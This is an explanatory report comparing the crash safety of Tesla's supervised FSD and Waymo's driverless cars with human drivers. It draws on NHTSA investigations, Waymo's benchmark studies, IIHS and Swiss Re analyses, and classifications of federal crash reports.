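In July NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. One question concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The update seems to have made the alert less effective, because, as Mueller and colleagues explain, a visual alert does little for a driver who is looking elsewhere.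 Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA asked for any studies that supported it. NHTSA also demanded the records related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of driving with cameras alone.

NHTSA also asked about Tesla's public statements. When a user asked whether drivers could now text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video in which a driver makes espresso with FSD on, leans back out of reach of the steering wheel and talks about taking a nap. In the Swedish experiment, drivers whom the researchers had explicitly warned still expected the car to save them. Messages like Musk's can only strengthen that expectation.

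The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Nine crashes are too few to show that FSD is worse than human drivers in fog, but they are better evidence of a specific fault, its late or missing alerts.

NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. It covers 2.88 million Teslas and followed 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 新华社. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described lane changes into oncoming traffic. A driver who is watching the road can usually stop a car that starts to roll through a red light, so most of the red-light crashes involved a failure by the driver as well as the software. In March 2026, Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall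 FSD* reported that three federal investigations of FSD were under way.

### Fatal crashes in 2025 and 2026

Two drivers died in October 2025 after their Teslas stopped in moving freeway traffic, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). On the evening of 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, when a truck knocked it into another truck. On 31 October, just after 3 am, a pickup truck ran into the back of another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. In its reports to NHTSA, Tesla gave both cars' speed as 0 mph and confirmed that driver assistance was engaged.

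The connection came to light only in August 2026. Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) explains how Electrek matched the place, time and vehicle in Tesla's heavily redacted federal reports with local news about fatal accidents. Lambert reported in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (2026) that Florida troopers had been unable to say why the first car had stopped.

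The software may have braked for something that wasn't there. Or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the cars slowed to a stop, as Autopilot does when a driver ignores every warning. In that case the safeguard would have left an unresponsive person in the path of fast traffic. The public parts of the reports don't show which explanation is right, or whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That inquiry dated from 2022, more than three years before these two crashes.

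In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a Tesla that crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three deadly crashes from the federal filings. "Engaged" means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it doesn't establish that the software caused the crash.

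Sometimes the human supervisor causes the crash. NTSB investigators confirmed in July 2026 that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The simple model omits crashes that supervisors cause by intervening wrongly. Adding their rate, h, gives f × (1 − p) + h. Removing the driver would eliminate h, which is an argument for driverless cars, but it would also set p to zero.

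### Tesla's case for supervised driving

Tesla responds to these investigations and studies that drivers crash less with FSD than without it. In its posts, the company describes driving with FSD (Supervised) as safer and points out that a computer never gets sleepy. Its main evidence is its own crash statistics, which have separate problems.

The argument is sound in principle. A distracted supervisor should be compared with the same person driving alone, who also gets tired and looks at the phone. If an unaided driver crashes once every 500,000 miles, a supervisor whose software errs every 20,000 miles has to catch more than 96 percent of the errors to crash less often. If the software errs every 200,000 miles, catching more than 60 percent is enough, and the 72 percent from the Swedish track would give one crash every 714,000 miles. Good software can therefore make driving safer even if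 its supervisors pay far too little attention. But if Tesla removed the driver from the car with the better software, that car would crash every 200,000 miles, two and a half times as often as the person driving alone.

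## Crash rates of driverless Waymo cars compared with human drivers

Driverless Waymos have nobody on board to catch the software's mistakes, so their crash record doesn't depend on an attentive supervisor. Waymo's researchers and IIHS have both compared that record with human driving and found that Waymo's cars crash much less often. For San Francisco, IIHS estimates a reduction of 35 percent, while Waymo estimates about 90 percent. Most of that difference comes from which crashes they count and which human driving they use for comparison.

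### Building a human benchmark

A fair comparison counts the same kinds of crashes for Waymo cars and human drivers. Waymo's federal reports include many more trivial crashes than police files do. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo has reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are recorded fairly well in both sources. It counts an injury to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car.

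The Waymo and human rates must also both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the national rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a taxi fleet were exactly as safe as the average driver, comparing its crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make it look more than 70 percent worse.

Waymo raises the human injury crash rate by 47 percent to account for crashes not reported to police. This correction uses a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 reported crashes represent about 100 actual ones. Reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74 percent. Waymo makes no correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments. Some of those probably go unreported too, so these comparisons likely understate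 Waymo's advantage slightly.

The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, and only the types of road on which Waymo's comparison is based, so it leaves out freeways. But streets within a city also differ. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of 5:

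0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5

If the fleet's crash rate is 2.5, that is 50 percent lower than the rate for people who drive in the same places, but only 17 percent lower than the citywide average. Comparing a fleet with the citywide average can also make it look safer than it is. A fleet that stayed in the suburbs and had the same rate of 2.5 would also be 17 percent below the average, but its rate would be 25 percent higher than that of suburban drivers. Waymo weights human crash rates by where its cars drive, using a grid of small map areas.

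Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car and the car wasn't legally parked, to match how police data treat human-driven vehicles. This leaves out crashes that a car provokes between other vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Even on an ordinary street, such a crash would not count against Waymo unless something also hit its car. The human benchmark leaves out such crashes too, but nobody knows whether the two gaps are the same size.

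### Waymo's results from 7.1 million to 271.3 million miles

*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) was Waymo's first large comparison with human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below. Later studies also found lower crash rates for Waymo, with a smaller difference when minor crashes were included.

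The next study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles, enough to split the crashes into eleven types. Compared with a human benchmark weighted by where Waymo drives, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer.

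Waymo now updates the comparison every quarter. It reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82 percent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The injury-crash reduction implies about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is between about 79 and 85 percent for injury crashes and between about 77 and 85 percent for airbag crashes.

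| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold and so accounts for most of the spread in the last column. San Francisco has the largest effect on the overall reduction because its benchmark is so high. It has 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73 percent.

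The results have been stable as the fleet has grown. In Waymo's data through December 2025, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 83 percent fewer with airbag deployments and 82 percent fewer with any injury. Waymo has since added about 100 million miles to the data, including its first from Atlanta. Over those extra miles, human drivers would have had roughly 360 injury crashes and Waymo had about 64, again 82 percent fewer. This suggests that the newer software is not markedly less safe, since a large decline would have shown up in a sample of that size.

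The reduction is far from uniform across types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
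| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The reduction is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. The interval for this reduction runs from about 36 to 58 percent, so chance doesn't explain why it is so much smaller than the others. It is smaller partly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. For front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, the reduction is 41 percent.

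The differences for two other types of airbag crash are not statistically significant. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and 19 airbag crashes that followed an earlier collision, compared with 30 expected.

### The IIHS study

To account for unreported crashes, Waymo scales up the human figures. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger instead left the human figures unchanged and counted only the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would have reported.

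The analysis started with 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both filed a report for each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were real crashes that happened on public roads with the automation on and had a usable description.

For each of these incidents, the researchers read the company's account and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They didn't go by repair costs or towing, because a light bump can break an expensive exposed sensor and leave a driverless car unable to continue. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. If two of the three researchers agreed on a case, their decision stood, and all three discussed the rest.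 They counted every "maybe" as reportable, which raises the companies' crash counts.

The final count was 64 reportable crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. In the same areas and years, about 900,000 vehicles driven by humans crashed in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with an injury was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure.

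| Area | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, so its true crash rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. The Phoenix comparison may make Waymo look slightly safer than it is. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300 at the time, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so police records there probably include more minor crashes by human drivers.

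The study also had too few crashes of some types to show much about them. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 percent lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's later total of nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 would be expected, is much better evidence.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers' classifications can be compared with whether the police were involved. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes that the IIHS researchers called reportable, 42 percent of those they called maybe reportable and 16 percent of the rest. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a written version of the test to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8 percent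 as reportable or maybe reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would fall from 68 to about 61 percent.

Only a much larger error would erase Waymo's advantage. The sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymos, most of them trivial. Of these, 64 were counted as reportable, and Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 were.

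A more serious weakness is that the researchers compared Waymo with human driving across whole urban areas, without weighting by location. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 percent of human drivers' reportable crashes. A fifth of the human drivers' crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Impacts are gentler on slow city streets, but there are more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so the mismatch could favour either Waymo or the human drivers.

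### Why the San Francisco results differ

The biggest reason IIHS's 35 percent is so far below Waymo's 90 percent is that the first covers all police-reportable crashes and the second covers injuries. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo had 0.31 per million miles and human drivers had 1.27, a reduction of about 75 percent. That figure is based on five Waymo crashes, so its interval is wide, from about 43 to 92 percent, and includes Waymo's 90 percent.

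Waymo has no visible advantage in the remaining, milder crashes. In San Francisco, its rate of reportable crashes without a recorded injury was about 1.25 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.13. However, the human rate may be too low. More than half of the human crashes in the San Francisco data involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, probably because police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes. That would make human drivers there look safer than they are.

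The benchmarks for injury crashes also differ enormously. IIHS's human rate is 1.27 per million miles and Waymo's is 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.87, which still leaves a factor of 3.6. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction brings the two benchmarks almost exactly together:

| Area | IIHS human injury rate | After correction for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
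| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. The IIHS figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city during the study. Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This approach is better in principle, but it needs an estimate of how far people drive in each small area. If that estimate is too low downtown, the human crash rate there comes out too high. Even so, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be about 64 percent below the corrected IIHS figure. Waymo therefore has an advantage on injuries in San Francisco with either benchmark, though the size of the advantage depends on which one is used.

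The periods also differ. The IIHS analysis runs only through the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven about four-fifths of its San Francisco miles since then.

### Waymo and Cruise compared with Uber drivers

Robotaxis are most naturally compared with ride-hail drivers, who work on the same streets and spend much of the day picking people up. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared the two in San Francisco, using the crashes and miles that companies report to California's regulators and the crash reports they file with NHTSA.

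| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a supervisor | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless paid service | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's 14 crashes are too few to distinguish its crash rate from Uber's, but Cruise's rate was about four times Uber's, a difference too large to be due to chance. Cruise's higher rate is a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

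The comparison is biased against both companies because they had to report every minor crash, while Uber drivers may not report theirs. This problem affects injury crashes less. About 24 percent of the Uber crashes involved an alleged injury, which implies 3.7 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had none. Chen and Shladover nevertheless considered the samples too small to judge safety. They also noted that ride-hail drivers are at higher risk because they tend to be younger, are more often male, and work longer hours than other drivers.

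No one appears to have repeated this comparison using Waymo's much larger recent mileage. Uber and Lyft had much of their later data redacted, and Waymo says no public source covers ride-hail crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes.

### Objections to the comparisons

Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) that the question was still open. One common reason for doubt is that Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies. They chose the outcomes and built the benchmarks, and the San Francisco figures show how much such choices can affect the results. An observer interviewed in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said no one else had taken on the work.

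Outsiders can check Waymo's figures. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and the company publishes its list of crashes, its miles and the benchmark data for download. The main papers also went through peer review. IIHS did its own filtering, built its own benchmark and paid for its own study, although two of the study's three researchers had earlier written a checklist of good practice with Waymo employees.

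IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the benchmark, and California's regulators also collect mileage from the company. False mileage is therefore a much less plausible problem than a badly chosen benchmark.

Another objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. A Streetsblog (2026) headline on the IIHS study called the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues accept that beating the benchmark does not make a driverless service "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

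The size of the reduction weakens this objection. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Some may well manage that, especially in modern cars, but excluding a minority of reckless drivers from the benchmark would not by itself bring the average down to Waymo's rate unless those drivers cause more than four-fifths of the crashes.

A low average crash rate also doesn't show that a car behaved as it should have in a particular case. The NTSB is investigating a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts two standards for judging such a crash. One compares the car with a typical person, and the car may have braked faster than that person could once the child appeared. The other, Koopman's, compares it with a careful driver, who would already have slowed down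 near a busy school, expecting a child to run out.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used hourly traffic data in *Do time of day and day of week matter* to study how human crash rates vary. They found that the rate per mile was highest between midnight and 4 am. Depending on the city and the severity of the crash, it was two to five times the overall average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. This counts against Chen and Shladover's view that early driverless cars had an advantage because they drove mostly at night, when the streets are emptier.

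People who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's fleet would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the general population. Compared with this more closely matched group, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (interval 77 to 88), 86 percent fewer airbag crashes (80 to 93) and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (78 to 100) over 127 million miles. Night driving therefore doesn't explain Waymo's low rates. But drunk and tired drivers are presumably part of the reason nights are dangerous, so matching the hours makes the benchmark even less like a careful driver.

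The objection that Waymo's comparison omits some driving conditions is correct. The comparison covers surface streets in five areas with little snow. Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a separate estimate, although freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the cities that IIHS studied. Waymo opened to the public in Denver after the period covered by the current data, and its crash rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles are not much of a guide to its safety on Denver's icy roads.

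Waymo has now driven more than enough miles for its injury rate to be compared with that of human drivers, although some critics also think the total distance is too small. A letter to a newspaper, *Don't let the robot drive yet*, called it "preposterous" to compare 33 million Waymo miles with the more than 3 trillion that Americans drive in a year. But this gap adds little uncertainty, because when one group is much larger than the other, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly changes the uncertainty interval.

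### Fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos

Driverless Waymos still haven't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of their rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Press reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, and the Waymo was empty each time.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a junction, including a Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
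- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, who relied on information from Waymo and the police.

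According to the available accounts, another driver or rider started the sequence of events in each case. Waymo's comparison would count any crash in which its car was hit, regardless of who started it, as the human benchmark does. The first two crashes happened within the period and areas covered by Waymo's current data, and they are probably two of the three crashes it counts as causing serious injury or death.

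IIHS's figures are a better benchmark than the national death rate because they exclude freeways and count vehicles involved in fatal crashes rather than deaths. Human drivers in the four cities IIHS covers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would be about six over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true total for that distance is two, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. This suggests fewer deaths but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the evidence would be considerably weaker if even one fatal crash were missing from the list.

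## Insurance claims and types of crash as checks on the crash rates

Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes depends on police reports and an estimate of how many crashes go unreported to the police. Insurance claims provide a check that uses different data on human drivers. A second check compares the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, which requires no mileage figures.

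### What a liability claim measures

A third-party liability claim is a request for compensation for an injury or property damage that someone else caused. If a pickup truck runs into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo in the crash-rate comparisons, but the claim goes to the truck driver's insurer. If the Waymo runs the light and hits the truck, the claim goes to Waymo. Claims are therefore better than crash counts for judging which crashes a driver caused. They are still imperfect, because people don't always claim for a scratch, and if a taxi brakes hard for no reason, the driver who hits it from behind may have to pay.

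Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's cars with claims against privately owned ones. The human benchmark covers more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles, according to Di Lillo and colleagues. Claim rates vary between neighbourhoods, so the researchers calibrated the benchmark by postcode to match where Waymo drove. Insurers normally use the postcode of the owner's home. If the researchers did too, the match is less precise, because a suburban driver who hits someone downtown would raise the suburb's claim rate and make downtown driving look safer than it is.

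### The Swiss Re studies

The first study, *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had no injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers, and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26. Human drivers would have had about four injury claims over that distance, so Waymo's true injury rate could have been close to 90 percent of the human one. Waymo also had fewer claims per mile than human drivers over 35 million miles of testing with an employee at the wheel, but that result reflects the employee's vigilance as well as the software.

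A follow-up study extended the comparison to 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, according to Jang's paper on insurance pricing. This was 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had.

The follow-up also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than this group. The percentages imply roughly these numbers of claims over the same distance:

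| Type of claim | Waymo | All human-driven cars | Human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 75 | 64 |
| Injury | 2 | 25 | 20 |

Newer cars had fewer claims than the average car, but Waymo had far fewer than either, so modern equipment explains little of its advantage. Waymo had only two injury claims, so chance could account for part of the difference, but the 95 percent interval implies at least 64 percent fewer injury claims than the newer cars had.

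Late claims add some uncertainty. An injured person may wait months before claiming, so insurers use past experience to estimate how many claims are still to come. With three more injury claims over the same miles, Waymo's reduction in injury claims relative to all human drivers would have fallen from 92 percent to a still large 80 percent.

These studies are only partly independent of Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also worked on Waymo's crash comparison at 7.1 million miles. Swiss Re supplied separate data on human drivers, which makes it much less likely that Waymo's results come from a mistake in correcting police records. But the claim rates depend on Waymo's mileage figures, and outsiders can't check the insurance records as they can Waymo's crash list.

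Waymo (2024) announced the follow-up as "robust evidence" that the company had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. That conclusion is too strong, because some victims never file a claim. Waymo's cameras also record its crashes, which probably helps it rebut weak claims that an ordinary driver's insurer would pay.

The claims data are also getting old. In late November 2026, Waymo's safety page still listed the 25-million-mile study as its latest claims evidence and as under peer review, although the fleet had by then driven more than ten times as far. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 270 injury claims over 271.3 million miles. A new study could therefore compare individual cities, which the earlier study could not do with only two injury claims.

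Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, says insurers need credible data on the frequency, causes and cost of losses before they can price automated miles differently from human ones. A fall in claims may not reduce costs by the same proportion. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) describes an underwriter's warning that exceptionally large jury awards ("nuclear verdicts") in American courts could keep robotaxi losses high even if fewer people are injured. The warning is a reason for caution about premiums, but it isn't evidence that the cars are more dangerous.

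### Comparing the mix of crashes

Researchers can compare the kinds of crash a company's cars and human drivers have even if the company doesn't publish its mileage. If 10 percent of human drivers' crashes involve a single vehicle, compared with 3 percent of a robotaxi fleet's, the difference doesn't depend on how far either group drove.

However, the mix of crash types doesn't show how many crashes there are in total. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix. One type's share can also fall because other types become more common. Suppose human drivers have 10 single-vehicle crashes and 90 others, and a fleet has 10 and 190 over the same distance. The fleet's single-vehicle share is half as large, but it is no better at avoiding those crashes.

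Jang's study of crash types applied this approach to the federal reports from every company that runs automated driving systems. Removing duplicates and cases that didn't qualify left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. The comparison with human drivers used only the 828 from 2021 to 2024, because the national sample of police-reported crashes ended in 2024. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned each incident a crash type based on the company's description.

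Jang filtered the reports in two ways to leave out trivial incidents. One filter kept only crashes with a visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, and the other applied a version of IIHS's reasonable-person test. Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared with both filters.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes persisted. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large.

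The single-vehicle result is more secure than the result for turns across traffic. Jang checked the language model's classifications against the coded fields in the federal reports and found that it had identified every single-vehicle crash but wrongly included some others. Correcting for this makes the driverless share even smaller. Jang could not check the result for turns across traffic directly, because the federal form has no field that identifies them. Classification errors could account for that result only if the model had missed more than half of those crashes. Jang also counted every crash with a left turn or U-turn, without using the model's classification. The driverless share was still lower in the main comparisons, but not after Jang weighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive.

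Waymo's own figures fit this pattern. Single-vehicle crashes make up about 1 percent of its injury crashes, compared with 7 percent of those expected of human drivers. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the shares are 8 and 39 percent. The agreement is useful because Jang used a different human sample, but both analyses rely on the reports Waymo files.

### Who runs into whom

In rear-end crashes, researchers can go a step further with a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses the cars that others hit as a stand-in for traffic as a whole. It assumes that a careless driver runs into whichever car happens to be in front. For any group of cars, the calculation is:

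crash involvement ratio = share of striking cars ÷ share of struck cars

Suppose taxis make up 10 percent of the cars that are hit from behind but 5 percent of the cars that hit them. Their ratio is 0.5, so they run into other cars half as often as expected from their share of traffic. The method gives plausible results for human drivers. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) found that drivers under 25, unlicensed drivers and cars at least ten years old were over-represented among the striking vehicles.

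Each ordinary rear-end crash has one striking and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars for human drivers as a whole is 1. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23, which means they ran into the car ahead about once for every eight times another car ran into them. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 0.143, but the interval was wider, from 0 to 0.45.

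Jang based these ratios on the coded points of contact because the language model was unreliable at identifying which car hit the other. According to the contact data, the automated car hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. The companies write the crash descriptions, and the model's answers tended to follow their framing even though Jang had told it to ignore fault.

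Hard braking could make the ratio misleading. If a fleet rear-ends 10 cars and is rear-ended by 40, its ratio is 0.25. If harder braking then raises the 40 to 80, the ratio falls to 0.125, although the fleet is no better at avoiding the car ahead. The concern has a basis in early test data. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found that rear-end collisions with the automated car in front were the most common type, and were twice as frequent as for conventional cars.

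Jang looked for signs of this problem in how the cars were moving at impact. In sideswipes, for example, 65 percent of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 6 percent of human-driven ones. In rear-end crashes, 52 percent of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 65 percent of human-driven ones, so Jang saw no sign that unusual stopping was distorting the ratio. This is weak evidence, because a car can brake hard and still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

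Waymo's crash rates provide a better test. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. In a sample of almost all Waymos, Jang's ratio of hitting another car to being hit was 0.114. Applied to the 88 crashes, that ratio gives about 79 in which another car hit the Waymo and 9 in which the Waymo hit another car. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each. This rough estimate combines data from different periods, but it suggests that other drivers run into Waymos about as often as into anyone else, while Waymos run into the car ahead almost 90 percent less often than human drivers do. If Waymos do brake abruptly, it doesn't seem to cause many additional injury crashes.

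### Problems in the federal data

Companies record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Counting only "None" gives 456 crashes from the comparison period, all but one of them Waymo's, so researchers might present a finding about Waymo as one about the industry. Including crashes with remote operators raises the total to 576, but some of those operators may have been driving the cars.

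Tows are also a poor measure of damage, because companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. In the full set of reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, sideswipes appeared 2.2 times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the figure fell to 0.34.

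Empty cars matter most for the comparison with human drivers, because a human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt, while about half of the driverless cars in the reports had nobody on board. Jang estimated that share from a question about seat belts, which includes the answer "No Passenger In Vehicle". Among the more serious crashes, 66 percent of the human ones involved an injury, compared with 28 percent of all the driverless ones and 44 percent of those with someone inside the driverless car. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. This figure is approximate because trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

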